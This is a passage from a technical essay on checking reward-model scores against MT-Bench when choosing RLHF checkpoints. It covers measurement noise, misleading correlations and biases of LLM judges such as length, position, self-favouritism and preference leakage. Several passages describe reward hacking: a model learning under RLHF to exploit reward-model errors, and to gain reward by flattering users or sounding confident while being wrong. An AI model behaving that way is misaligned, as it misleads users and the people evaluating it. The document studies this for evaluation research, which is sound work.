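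Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward score to choose checkpoints for two baselines, versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 collections of language tasks. The FLAN model's reward levelled off after about 400,000 training examples, and they kept the highest-scoring checkpoint, at 896,000. Once the reward has levelled off, which checkpoint scores highest may be largely due to chance. The choice probably mattered little here, because labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time, and a slightly better checkpoint would not have closed that gap.

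In all these cases the reward score helped to choose a model, but the model was not trained to maximize it. RLHF does train a model to maximize the score, which can teach it to exploit the reward model's errors. A score that is a good stand-in for MT-Bench during supervised fine-tuning may therefore be a worse one during RLHF.

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of their chat model. For each version, they tried several training variants and first compared them by their scores from the latest reward models, which saved money and time. People evaluated only the major versions.

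Touvron and colleagues also checked the reward models' scores against ratings from three annotators, who used a 7-point scale, and found that they agreed well overall. To detect any drift away from human preferences, they also scored answers with a more general reward model trained on a range of public datasets. They saw no such drift and suggested that regular updates of the reward models may have helped. They also included answers from both the new and previous versions of the chat model in the next round of human labelling, so they could compare the two directly without extra labelling.

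Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT was smaller when GPT-4 judged the answers than when Meta's own reward models did, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time under GPT-4. Reward-model scores can thus correctly show that a model is improving but overstate how good it has become.

A rising average can also hide a decline in one skill. The third RLHF version of Llama 2 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines, even though the models improved overall. MT-Bench could easily miss this too, since it has only ten writing questions. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, PPO raised the MT-Bench score from 7.96 to 8.13, while accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 60.3% to 56.3%.

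Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran the most direct test against human judgment. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they had crowdworkers compare checkpoints from the same run and calculated Elo ratings from the choices. Reward scores predict the size of Elo differences as well as the order of the checkpoints, because under the Bradley–Terry model a gain of 1 point in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The models improved significantly during training, but their Elo ratings did not match the reward models' predictions. The researchers attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the answers becoming less like those the reward models had learned from.

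Human comparisons are slow, so Bai and colleagues devised a faster test. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the chat model against the first reward model and used the second only to score the checkpoints. In every run the two scores agreed closely at first and then diverged, and the second model's score was lower. Some of the later gains in the training reward therefore came from errors specific to the first reward model.

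The lower score may still be too high, because both reward models were trained on the same kind of data and may share errors. The chat model can exploit a shared error without the two scores diverging. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason.

They also found that reward models are less accurate when the answers are better. A reward model trained on all their data was right on 74% of test pairs from their early models, 70% from models that used best-of-n sampling and 67% from RLHF models. If the reward model errs equally often whichever model gave the better answer, a true lead of 10 percentage points is measured as 4.8 points at 74% accuracy and 3.4 points at 67%. Late checkpoints are therefore harder to rank both because they are more alike and because the reward model is less accurate on their answers.

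Human raters have the same difficulty. In the Llama 2 evaluation, agreement among raters, measured by Gwet's AC2 (where 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lower when the two models being compared had similar win rates.

### Differences smaller than MT-Bench's noise

An MT-Bench score is the average of 160 grades. If the grades are independent and have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of the score is 2.5 / √160, or about 0.2 points. Grades for the two turns of a conversation are probably correlated, though, because a model that misunderstands a question will often do badly on the follow-up. With a correlation of 0.5 between turns, the standard error rises to 0.24. If the second grade always equaled the first, the test would effectively have only 80 grades, and the standard error would be 0.28.

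When a developer compares two checkpoints whose scores each have a standard error of 0.2, the difference has a standard error of 0.28 and a 95% margin of ±0.55 points. That margin overstates the uncertainty, because both checkpoints answer the same 80 questions and a hard question lowers both scores. If their grades on the same question correlate at 0.7, the margin falls to about ±0.30.

The values of 2.5 and 0.7 are assumptions, and grades for strong models may vary less because many are close to 10. But these values still give a sense of how small the published differences are. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports MT-Bench scores for two models before PPO and after four variants of it. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) compares methods of training on preference pairs and notes that MT-Bench scores vary less between methods than AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard scores do. The table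 compares the observed range of scores (highest minus lowest) with the range that noise alone would typically produce if all the models were equally good.

| Models compared | Number of models | Observed range | Typical range from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B before and after standard PPO | 2 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B before and after standard PPO | 2 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8B after four variants of PPO | 4 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
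| Mistral-7B after four variants of PPO | 4 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Main models in *HelpSteer2* | 7 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct after 13 training methods, one of two datasets | 13 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

Only the first difference is clearly larger than noise. The other models may differ in quality, but one MT-Bench run per model is not enough to tell. Differences tend to be larger when training starts from a weaker model. *Sail into the Headwind* reports scores from 6.2 to 7.1 on the same dataset as the last row, for a version of Llama3-8B without Meta's chat training.

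When scores are this close, two benchmarks can rank the same models differently. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard put 16 of the 21 pairs of HelpSteer2 models in opposite orders. Arena-Hard's confidence intervals extend more than 2 points either way, which is wide compared with the differences between most of these models. A reward model that matched one benchmark's order would differ from the other's, and neither order is reliable enough to show that the reward model is wrong.

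When a developer chooses a checkpoint by its MT-Bench score, noise also inflates that score. Under the same assumptions, the highest-scoring of 16 equally good checkpoints would score about 0.19 points above their average by luck. The HelpSteer2 PPO model scored 0.17 points above the supervised model it started from. The supervised model's score may be inflated in the same way, which would partly offset the PPO model's inflation, but a fair comparison would grade new answers from both models after the checkpoints were chosen.

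Detecting a true difference of 0.1 points between two checkpoints requires a 95% margin of error no larger than 0.1 points. With the values assumed here, that takes about 1,440 grades per checkpoint, or 720 two-turn questions, nine times as many as MT-Bench has.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

A correlation of 0.8 between reward-model and MT-Bench scores across ten checkpoints may simply reflect that both scores usually rise during training, since any two quantities that rise together are correlated. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), for example, the average answer length rose steadily with the average reward score early in a PPO run. Length would therefore correlate strongly with reward across those checkpoints, but that would not make it a good measure of quality.

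The size of this effect depends on how much the model improves. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, PPO raised Llama3-8B's MT-Bench score from 7.34 to 8.00. If ten checkpoints were evenly spaced along that rise, and each was measured with a random error of 0.11 points (what remains of the 0.2 after removing the effect of shared questions), a reward score that rose in a straight line would have a correlation of about 0.90 with the MT-Bench scores. For Mistral-7B, which improved only from 7.65 to 7.84, the correlation would be about 0.51. The training step number would give the same correlations, because this reward score contains no other information about individual checkpoints.

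A better test is to correlate the changes in reward score and MT-Bench score between checkpoints. This removes any steady trend, and in both imagined runs the correlation would be about zero. However, each measured change in MT-Bench contains the errors of two scores, about 0.15 points in all. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, even a reward score that tracked them perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.55 with the measured changes. A low correlation is therefore evidence against a reward model only if the developer has first reduced the noise in MT-Bench.

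Ten checkpoints are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. To find a 95% interval for a correlation r, statisticians usually convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3) for n independent observations. With r = 0.8 and n = 10, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.38. The interval for z runs from 0.36 to 1.84, which converts back to an interval for r of about 0.34 to 0.95.

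Saving checkpoints more often adds only limited information, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. If the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints' scores is a on one measure and b on the other, n checkpoints give roughly as much information as n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab) independent ones. With a and b both 0.7, 20 checkpoints count as about 7. If the two measures correlate at r = 0.8, the 95% confidence interval is then 0.12 to 0.97. Treating all 20 checkpoints as independent would narrow it to 0.55 to 0.92.

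Even a reliably high correlation may not help a developer find the best checkpoint. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) tested whether standard benchmarks predict which language models make good reward models. Across about 40 models, some benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with the final results but were relatively poor at identifying the very best models. A correlation over a whole training run has the same weakness, because it can come mostly from early checkpoints that developers can already rule out.

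### How to check the agreement

A developer can avoid most of these problems by fixing the procedure before training starts, so that every checkpoint gets the same prompts, instructions, length limit and method of choosing words. *PragReST* (2026), a paper on training models to understand implied meaning, is a good example. It scored every checkpoint of a model on the same held-out questions, after removing any that appeared in the reinforcement learning data, and generated one answer per question with no randomness. But it scored the answers with the training reward, so the results show whether the model's gains carry over to new questions but not whether it has learned to exploit errors in the reward.

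Comparing checkpoints with a Bradley–Terry reward model requires scoring them all on the same prompts. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes to score each checkpoint by its average reward on the hardest few percent of recent training samples. This takes almost no extra compute, because the rewards already exist. But each checkpoint is then scored on a different set of prompts, so the averages are not comparable if the rewards come from a Bradley–Terry model.

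Calculating two reward scores for each checkpoint can help explain a disagreement with MT-Bench. The first score covers the checkpoint's MT-Bench answers, with the whole conversation as input for the second turn, so that the reward model and the judge score the same text. The second covers a larger set of separate prompts, which is what the developer would use in practice. If only the first score agrees with MT-Bench, the prompts are the likely problem and a different set may help. If neither agrees, the reward model and the judge probably value different things.

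The reward model used to check the run should be different from the one that provides the training target. Ideally it should also have different training data and a different base model, to reduce the shared errors that Bai and colleagues warned about. Scoring the checkpoints with the training reward model as well takes little extra compute, and a widening gap between the two scores is a warning sign. The checking model must also stay the same throughout the run, because updating it partway may make the average score jump even if the chat model has not improved. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), longer training raised a reward model's scores without making it much better at separating chosen from rejected answers.

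The average reward score can hide changes in the distribution of scores. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that reward scores on held-out prompts kept the same distribution while training was stable but developed a long tail after the model collapsed into repetitive patterns. The researchers argue that the best checkpoint comes before the collapse. Plotting all the scores for each checkpoint takes little extra work and can reveal this kind of collapse.

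The developer should run MT-Bench several times on each checkpoint, ideally with new answers each time. Grading the same answers again averages out only the judge's randomness, while new answers also average out the chat model's. The chat model must choose its words with some randomness, or every run will produce nearly the same answers. The developer should grade the checkpoints in random order with one fixed version of the judge, so that an update to the judge can't be mistaken for progress in training. Ten checkpoints from each of three training runs, with five sets of answers per checkpoint, require 150 MT-Bench runs. At the 2024 price of about $10 each, these cost about $1,500, which is reasonable if the reward score then replaces MT-Bench in many later runs.

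An LLM judge can also measure the change between neighbouring checkpoints by comparing their answers directly. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to compare each new checkpoint's answers with those of the previous one on 253 prompts, and stopped training when the average win rate across this and a second test fell. A win rate over 253 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so one poor result is weak evidence that a model has stopped improving.

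Several runs with different random seeds are more useful than extra checkpoints from a single run because they provide independent evidence. The developer should calculate the correlations within each run and then compare them across runs. Pooling all the checkpoints would mix in differences between runs, and a reward model can rank the runs correctly without ranking the checkpoints within any of them correctly. For each run, it makes sense to report the correlation of scores, the correlation of changes in scores, and how well step number and average answer length predict MT-Bench, since a reward score that predicts it no better than these two adds no useful information.

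The most practical measure is how much quality the developer loses by trusting the reward score. To find this loss, the developer picks the checkpoint with the highest reward, grades new answers from every checkpoint, and compares the chosen checkpoint with the best and the last. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats checkpoint selection in this way, as a decision made with limited data. It uses the last checkpoint as a baseline and, where separate validation data is available, fixes every choice before the test results are seen.

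*Scoring What Matters* (2026) chose checkpoints using 64 prompts and tested the choices on 64 others, with 64 new answers to each prompt from every candidate. Of 72 choices, 71 matched the checkpoint that did best in the test. The other choice scored an estimated 0.151 lower than the best checkpoint on the study's quality score. The researchers caution that the test only estimates which checkpoint is best.

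A reward score that correlates only modestly with MT-Bench could still be good enough for choosing a checkpoint, if its picks are rarely more than 0.1 MT-Bench points below the best. Even a score with a correlation of 0.9 would be useless for this purpose if keeping the last checkpoint worked just as well.

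## Errors of the MT-Bench judge, and which of them reward models share

An LLM judge makes systematic errors, such as giving higher grades to longer answers. A reward model that makes the same error agrees more with MT-Bench than one that doesn't, though this makes neither measure better at recognising quality. A reward model without the error can therefore lose agreement on answers it scores correctly.

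### How a shared error raises agreement

Suppose a developer scores several chat models with both measures, and each model's scores are the sum of three parts:

reward score = quality + bias + noise in the reward score

judge's grade = quality + bias + noise in the grade

The bias is extra credit added to both scores for something other than quality, such as a confident tone. Suppose also that the parts are uncorrelated and that each has a variance of 1 across the models. Each total then has a variance of 3. The two totals share quality and bias, so their covariance is 2 and their correlation is 2/3, or 0.67. But each total's covariance with quality is only 1, so its correlation with quality is 1/√3, or 0.58.

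| Bias | Reward score and grade | Reward score and quality | Grade and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures have the same bias | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Each measure has a different, unrelated bias | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| The two biases are equal and opposite | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Only the judge's grade has a bias | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Neither measure has a bias | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When the reward model and the MT-Bench judge share a bias, the agreement between their scores doubles from 0.33 to 0.67, but neither score tracks quality any better. Removing the shared bias from the reward score lowers its agreement with MT-Bench from 0.67 to 0.41 and raises its correlation with quality from 0.58 to 0.71.

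If the models don't differ in quality, the correlation between the two scores is still 0.50, because both scores include the same bias. Averaging over more prompts makes this worse, since it shrinks the noise but not the bias. If the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.1, the correlation rises to 0.91.

These variances are invented. How much the problem matters in practice depends on how large the judge's errors are and which of them reward models also make.

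### Order of presentation

Judges that compare two answers often prefer the one they read first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice and asked three judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the questions, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first on 30% of the questions and whichever came second on 5%. Adding three example judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive.

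This error affects only MT-Bench's pairwise mode, where it mostly produces extra ties. In the usual mode, the judge grades one answer at a time, as a reward model does. When GPT-4's single grades and pairwise verdicts both produced a winner on the first turn, they agreed 97% of the time.

Reward models are sensitive to position in another way. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions and varied the position of the correct option. All five were affected, with deviations of 2% to 28% across positions. Most MT-Bench answers are free text, so this bias probably has little effect on how well reward scores agree with MT-Bench.

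### Length

To test whether judges reward padding, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put it before the original list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in 2. All the judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so they were responding to the padding.

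GPT-4 therefore resisted the crudest form of padding, but its verdicts still correlate with answer length. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), a paper on a tool for analysing evaluations, re-examined the published MT-Bench votes and found that longer answers had a much higher win rate with both GPT-4 and human voters. The longer answers may have come from better models, and if people like length for its own sake, a judge that shares the preference predicts their votes correctly.

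Answer length can correlate strongly with MT-Bench score just because it separates weak models from strong ones, as the HelpSteer2 experiments show. Wang and colleagues report the average MT-Bench answer length of nine models they trained from the same base model. Across all nine, length and score correlate at about 0.97. But two of the nine were trained on weaker data and wrote much shorter answers. Among the other seven, whose answers average between 1,444 and 1,532 characters, the correlation is about −0.43, so length does not explain the order of the strong models.

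Fein and colleagues tested five reward models more directly, using school maths problems, whose answers can be made longer without becoming less correct. For each problem, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length (about 180 words) and with a padded version of the correct one (about 480 words). A reward model without a length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. The oldest model, based on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the lengths were similar but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

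The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. Answer length also correlates less with human ratings of helpfulness in newer data, at 0.08 in HelpSteer2 compared with 0.20 in the older HelpSteer data.

Whether a reward model shares the judge's length bias therefore depends on its age and training data. An older reward model may agree with a judge that favors long answers because it shares that bias, while a newer one may disagree because it has the opposite bias. In the simple model above, opposite biases of equal size cancel the contribution of quality, so the correlation is zero.

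### Style and correctness

The MT-Bench judge's instructions don't specify how much each quality, such as accuracy or depth, should count towards the grade. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) investigated how judges weight such criteria using Arena-Hard-Auto, whose judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. They asked the judge for separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and for an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the models' style scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

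The 0.999 does not prove that style determines the verdict. The judge gave all the verdicts together, so an overall judgment made on other grounds may have shaped its style rating. Feuer and colleagues avoided this problem in their second experiment by altering their top-scoring model's answers in several ways and measuring how much its score fell.

| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
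|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

It is reasonable to penalize sarcasm somewhat more than a single false statement, because sarcasm changes every sentence while one false statement leaves most of a long answer correct. The penalty for compression is harder to defend. The shorter answers lost almost five times as much as the answers with a wrong fact, even though the rewriting model was told to keep every factual claim. A false statement is usually worse for a user who acts on the answer.

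The experiment used Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts and GPT-4o-mini as judge, so its percentages do not carry over to MT-Bench. But a judge that gives so little weight to errors would have the same weakness when it grades single answers from 1 to 10. The weakness might even be worse there, because the judge has no second answer that might reveal the mistake.

Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard's ranking correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's, but at only 0.40 with HELM's and 0.51 with LiveBench's. HELM and LiveBench are collections of tests with known correct answers. Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, correlated with them at 0.68 and 0.65. Arena-Hard's judge therefore seems to track measurable correctness less closely than people do, although eight models are too few to be sure.

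Reward models also favor confident wording, even at the expense of correctness. Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without this hedge to the same answer with it. When choosing between a hedged correct answer and a direct wrong one, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. If the MT-Bench judge also favors confident wording, as the large penalties for tone suggest it might, a model that learns to sound certain will score higher on both measures without becoming more accurate.

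A related error is favoring answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model could answer correctly without it. The reward models then scored the wrong answer higher in 24% to 63% of cases. This matters for real conversations, but few MT-Bench questions include a user's opinion. A chat model could therefore become much more flattering, and gain reward for it, without any change in its MT-Bench score.

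### The judge's own model family

Early evidence that judges favour their own answers was weak. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate on MT-Bench than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the judges were biased towards their own answers. Such bias was hard to identify because a judge may rank its own answers highly on merit.

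*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) separates these explanations by comparing each judge's ranking of its own work with the rankings that outside judges give the same work. The test covers medical conversations of 2, 4, 6 and 8 turns. At every length, the judges as a group ranked their own conversations higher than outsiders did, and the differences between lengths were no larger than chance would explain. Qwen 3.5 122B fell from first place at two turns to eighth at eight turns, but it still ranked its own conversations too high. Claude Opus, by contrast, ranked its own conversations lower than the outside judges did, even though they improved with length and it placed them above 88% of their competitors at eight turns.

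*Hy-MultiTurn*, by contrast, found no clear favouritism in long conversations. After allowing for each judge's leniency and each model's ability, models received only 0.4 percentage points more from judges of their own family, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The format may explain the difference, because judging specific items leaves less room for taste than ranking whole conversations. Hy-MultiTurn's judges made 77,481 decisions on such items, and pairs of judges agreed on 94% of them. MT-Bench's single grade for overall quality is closer to ranking, so it is probably more exposed to favouritism.

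A judge can also favour models trained on answers from its own model family. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the original three models judge the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. For each pair of judges, their leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

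For GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral-7B students, the score was 23.6%. If the effect were equal for both judges, each student would have a win rate of about 62% under its own judge and 38% under the rival judge, so the choice of judge would decide which student won. The effect shrank as the judge's connection to the source of the training data weakened.

| Source of the student's training answers | Average leakage score |
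|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A different model in the judge's own series | 8.9% |
| A different series from the judge's family | 2.8% |

When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing, so the leakage did not depend on recognising the students. But a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style reduced the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, while changing only the wording reduced it to 11.2%.

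For GPT-4o and Llama, the leakage score was close to zero with both student models. This doesn't show that either judge is unbiased, because the score compares the two judges with each other and involves no human votes. If the two have similar preferences, they could both overrate the same student and still get a score of zero.

Reward models are similarly sensitive to style. For each of 4,800 answers, Fein and colleagues measured how typical it was of each of ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen language models, relative to the other nine, and compared this with the reward scores. The correlations, whether positive or negative, averaged only about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. When squared, these correspond to 4% to 16% of the variation in reward ranks. They could not test GPT or Claude styles because the method requires word probabilities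 that the developers of those models don't release, so it is unknown how often a reward model and a GPT-4 judge favour the same styles.

### Mathematics and reasoning

A judge that cannot tell whether an answer is correct has to rely on how convincing the answer looks. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths questions with answers from two weak models, presented in both orders. In 14 of 20 judgments, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. GPT-4 could often solve the same problem when asked separately, but the answer it was grading misled it. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6. Having it write a solution without seeing the answers, then grade with that solution as a reference, reduced them to 3.

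GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that MT-Bench adopted for mathematics, reasoning and coding, which make up 30 of its 80 questions. Wang and colleagues found that 13 of these 30 references were wrong. A wrong reference can lower the grade of a correct answer and raise the grade of an answer that repeats GPT-4's mistake. If each wrong reference moved both grades for its question by 2 points, a model's MT-Bench score would move by 26 × 2 / 160, or about 0.33, which is as large as the range of scores among the seven main HelpSteer2 models.

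Reward models have no reference answer and do not work through a problem before scoring it. Their ability to recognise correct reasoning depends heavily on their training data. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four preference datasets, and its accuracy on the maths and coding pairs of RewardBench ranged from 54.9%, little better than guessing, to 90.7%. GPT-4 judges without a reference answer scored 83% to 87% on those pairs, so a good reward model can be more accurate than they are.

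Even so, a good reward model would disagree with MT-Bench on questions with wrong references, and that disagreement would count in its favour. A weak reward model is more likely to share the judge's errors, since both may accept a fluent wrong answer. A developer can calculate agreement on these 30 questions separately and check the correct answers by hand.

### A different version of the judge

MT-Bench scores also depend on the judge's version. Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4-0613 with the later GPT-4-0125-preview and corrected the wrong reference answers. Across ten models, MT-Bench scores explained 70.3% of the variation in Chatbot Arena ratings (R² from a straight-line fit) with the old judge and 81.9% with the new one.

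The improvement is smaller than it looks. The old judge's scores put 7 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order to Chatbot Arena, and the new judge's scores put 6. The only pair that changed is Mixtral and a version of GPT-3.5, which are 1 Elo point apart in the Arena and 0.01 apart under the new judge. The new scores fit a straight line better, but they are hardly more useful to a developer who only needs a ranking. With ten models, the 95% intervals for the underlying correlations also overlap widely, at about 0.44 to 0.96 for the old judge and 0.64 to 0.98 for the new one. The references changed together with the judge, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

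The new judge graded 0.83 points lower on average, but the drop ranged from 0.52 for Claude 3 Opus to 1.03 for Yi-34B. Subtracting the average from old scores to compare them with new ones would therefore leave errors of up to 0.31 points.

One of the changes fits the idea that judges favour related models. The old judge scored GPT-4-0314, its immediate predecessor, 0.54 points above Claude 3 Sonnet. The new judge reduced that lead to 0.14, while Arena voters rated Claude 3 Sonnet higher by 5 Elo points. A reward model trained on human votes would have scored the two about equally, so it would have disagreed with the old MT-Bench more than with the new one, without itself changing.

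### Reward models that learned from GPT-4

Some reward models are trained without human votes. The developers of the chat model Starling-7B had GPT-4 rank several answers to each prompt, trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the chat model. GPT-4 then graded the chat model on MT-Bench. Any preference reflected in GPT-4's rankings could therefore have passed through the reward model into the answers that GPT-4 graded.

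This arrangement was common in 2024. Wang and colleagues list both Starling-34B and ArmoRM as trained on data from GPT-4. Such a reward model can still follow human preferences, as ArmoRM shows by ranking among JuStRank's ten best judges. But when such a model agrees with a GPT-4 judge, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from a reward model trained on human judgments. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, for example, GPT-4 labelled the test pairs, so some of Starling-34B's advantage over the older GPT-J reward model may come from having learned GPT-4's preferences.

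A reward model can inherit a judge's errors even when the judge has instructions to avoid them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) has Gemma, Google's open model, choose between answers under written principles that discourage flattery, then fits a reward model to those choices. The reward model still gave positive weight to flattery.

Training a model on a judge's choices seems to pass on the judge's preferences less strongly than training it on the judge's answers. In the Preference Leakage experiments, the average leakage score was 23.6% for students that imitated the judge's answers and 5.2% for students trained with DPO on the judge's choices between other models' answers. The DPO result is closer to Starling's method, but it may understate the effect there, because reinforcement learning generates new answers and can push the model much further towards whatever the reward model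 scores highly.

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, used human raters to check whether GPT-4's own preferences had inflated an MT-Bench score. They trained two copies of the chat model Zephyr-7B with DPO, one on GPT-4-Turbo's preferences and one on human preferences. GPT-4's MT-Bench grades averaged 6.994 for the first copy and 6.722 for the second. Three annotators then compared all 160 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. By majority vote, the copy trained on GPT-4-Turbo's preferences won 63 comparisons and the copy trained on human preferences won 46, with 51 ties.

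The model with the higher MT-Bench score also won more of the human verdicts, which counts against favouritism having created the whole gap. But a split at least as uneven as 63 to 46 would occur about 13% of the time if the two models were equally good, so the human verdicts do not rule that out.

Other results in the paper make it doubtful that the source of the preferences mattered at all. Devanathan and colleagues repeated the training after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of the pairs. With half of the pairs swapped, the labels carry almost no information about anyone's preferences, yet the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's preferences outscored the one trained on human preferences by 7.081 to 6.703, a larger gap than the original 0.27 points. Changing one training setting also raised the model trained on unaltered human preferences to 7.184, above every version trained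 on GPT-4-Turbo's. The original gap may therefore come from noise and training settings, and it is weak evidence for either favouritism or the superiority of GPT-4's labels.

### Whether judges agree with people as well as people do

GPT-4's pairwise verdicts on MT-Bench agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. People who defend LLM judges cite this level of agreement and add that human raters also make mistakes. However, the usual MT-Bench score comes from single grades, which Zheng and colleagues turned into comparisons by treating equal grades as ties. Whether single grades match human judgments as often as people match each other depends on how ties are counted.

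| Comparisons included | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| First turn, without ties | 85% | 81% |
| Second turn, without ties | 84% | 82% |
| First turn, with ties | 60% | 63% |
| Second turn, with ties | 59% | 67% |

When ties are excluded, GPT-4's grades agree with a person's choice slightly more often than another person's choice would. When ties are included, they agree less often than another person's would, and the gap is widest on follow-up questions. Part of this gap comes from the 10-point scale, on which many answers get the same grade even though a person sees a difference.

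When a person disagreed with GPT-4's judgment, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The reasoning may have included points they had missed, or may only have been persuasive.

Newer studies of multi-turn conversations mostly support the judge's defenders. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), one author checked 80 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 74, or 92.5% (95% interval about 85% to 97%). The check relied on one person, who was not independent of the study.

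*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a test of travel assistants, has better evidence. Three annotators and a judge rated multi-turn conversations on four criteria. The judge's ratings differed from an annotator's by 0.52 on average, while the annotators' ratings differed from their own median by 0.48. The researchers took the small gap as a sign that the judge is nearly as good as a person, but the judge was closer to the annotators than they were to each other. For any three ratings, the average distance between two raters is exactly twice the average distance from the median, so two annotators differed by 0.96 on average. The judge was also almost as close to the annotators as any judge could be, because no rating has a smaller average distance from the three than their median. However, a judge that gave every conversation a typical rating might also do well if the ratings varied little.

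Yet a judge can agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still have a large bias. Suppose a person's rating is quality plus personal noise, and a judge's rating is quality plus a bias, where all three parts are independent and have a variance of 1. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.50, and so do the judge's ratings with each person's, which makes the judge look as good as a human rater. But averaging many people's ratings cancels their noise and approaches quality, while averaging many ratings from the same judge keeps its bias, so the correlation with quality never exceeds 0.71. Agreement with individual people therefore shows that a judge can replace one rater, but MT-Bench uses it to replace a population of voters.

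Tests with known errors don't need human ratings. *RankJudge* (2026) generates multi-turn conversations based on documents and inserts errors of chosen types, so researchers know in advance which conversation is worse. A developer could run a reward model on the same conversations to see whether it overlooks the same errors as the judge, which agreement statistics alone can't show.

### Whether a bias cancels between checkpoints

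Defenders also argue that many biases don't matter when a developer compares checkpoints of one model. If a judge adds half a point to every answer from its own model family, it raises every checkpoint's score equally and the differences between them don't change. This is correct for any bias that stays constant during training, so family favouritism is a much smaller problem for choosing checkpoints than for ranking models from different companies.

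The effect of length bias on a comparison depends on how much the models' answers differ in length. Among the seven main HelpSteer2 models, average answer length varies by only 6%, so the bias would mostly cancel. But when Wang and colleagues trained a model on the weaker Open Assistant data and then produced a version guided by their reward model, the average answer grew by 48%, from 676 to 1,001 characters, and the MT-Bench score rose from 6.75 to 7.44. The second model was probably better, since its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 also rose, from 13.9% to 20.9%. These figures don't show how much of the MT-Bench gain came from length.

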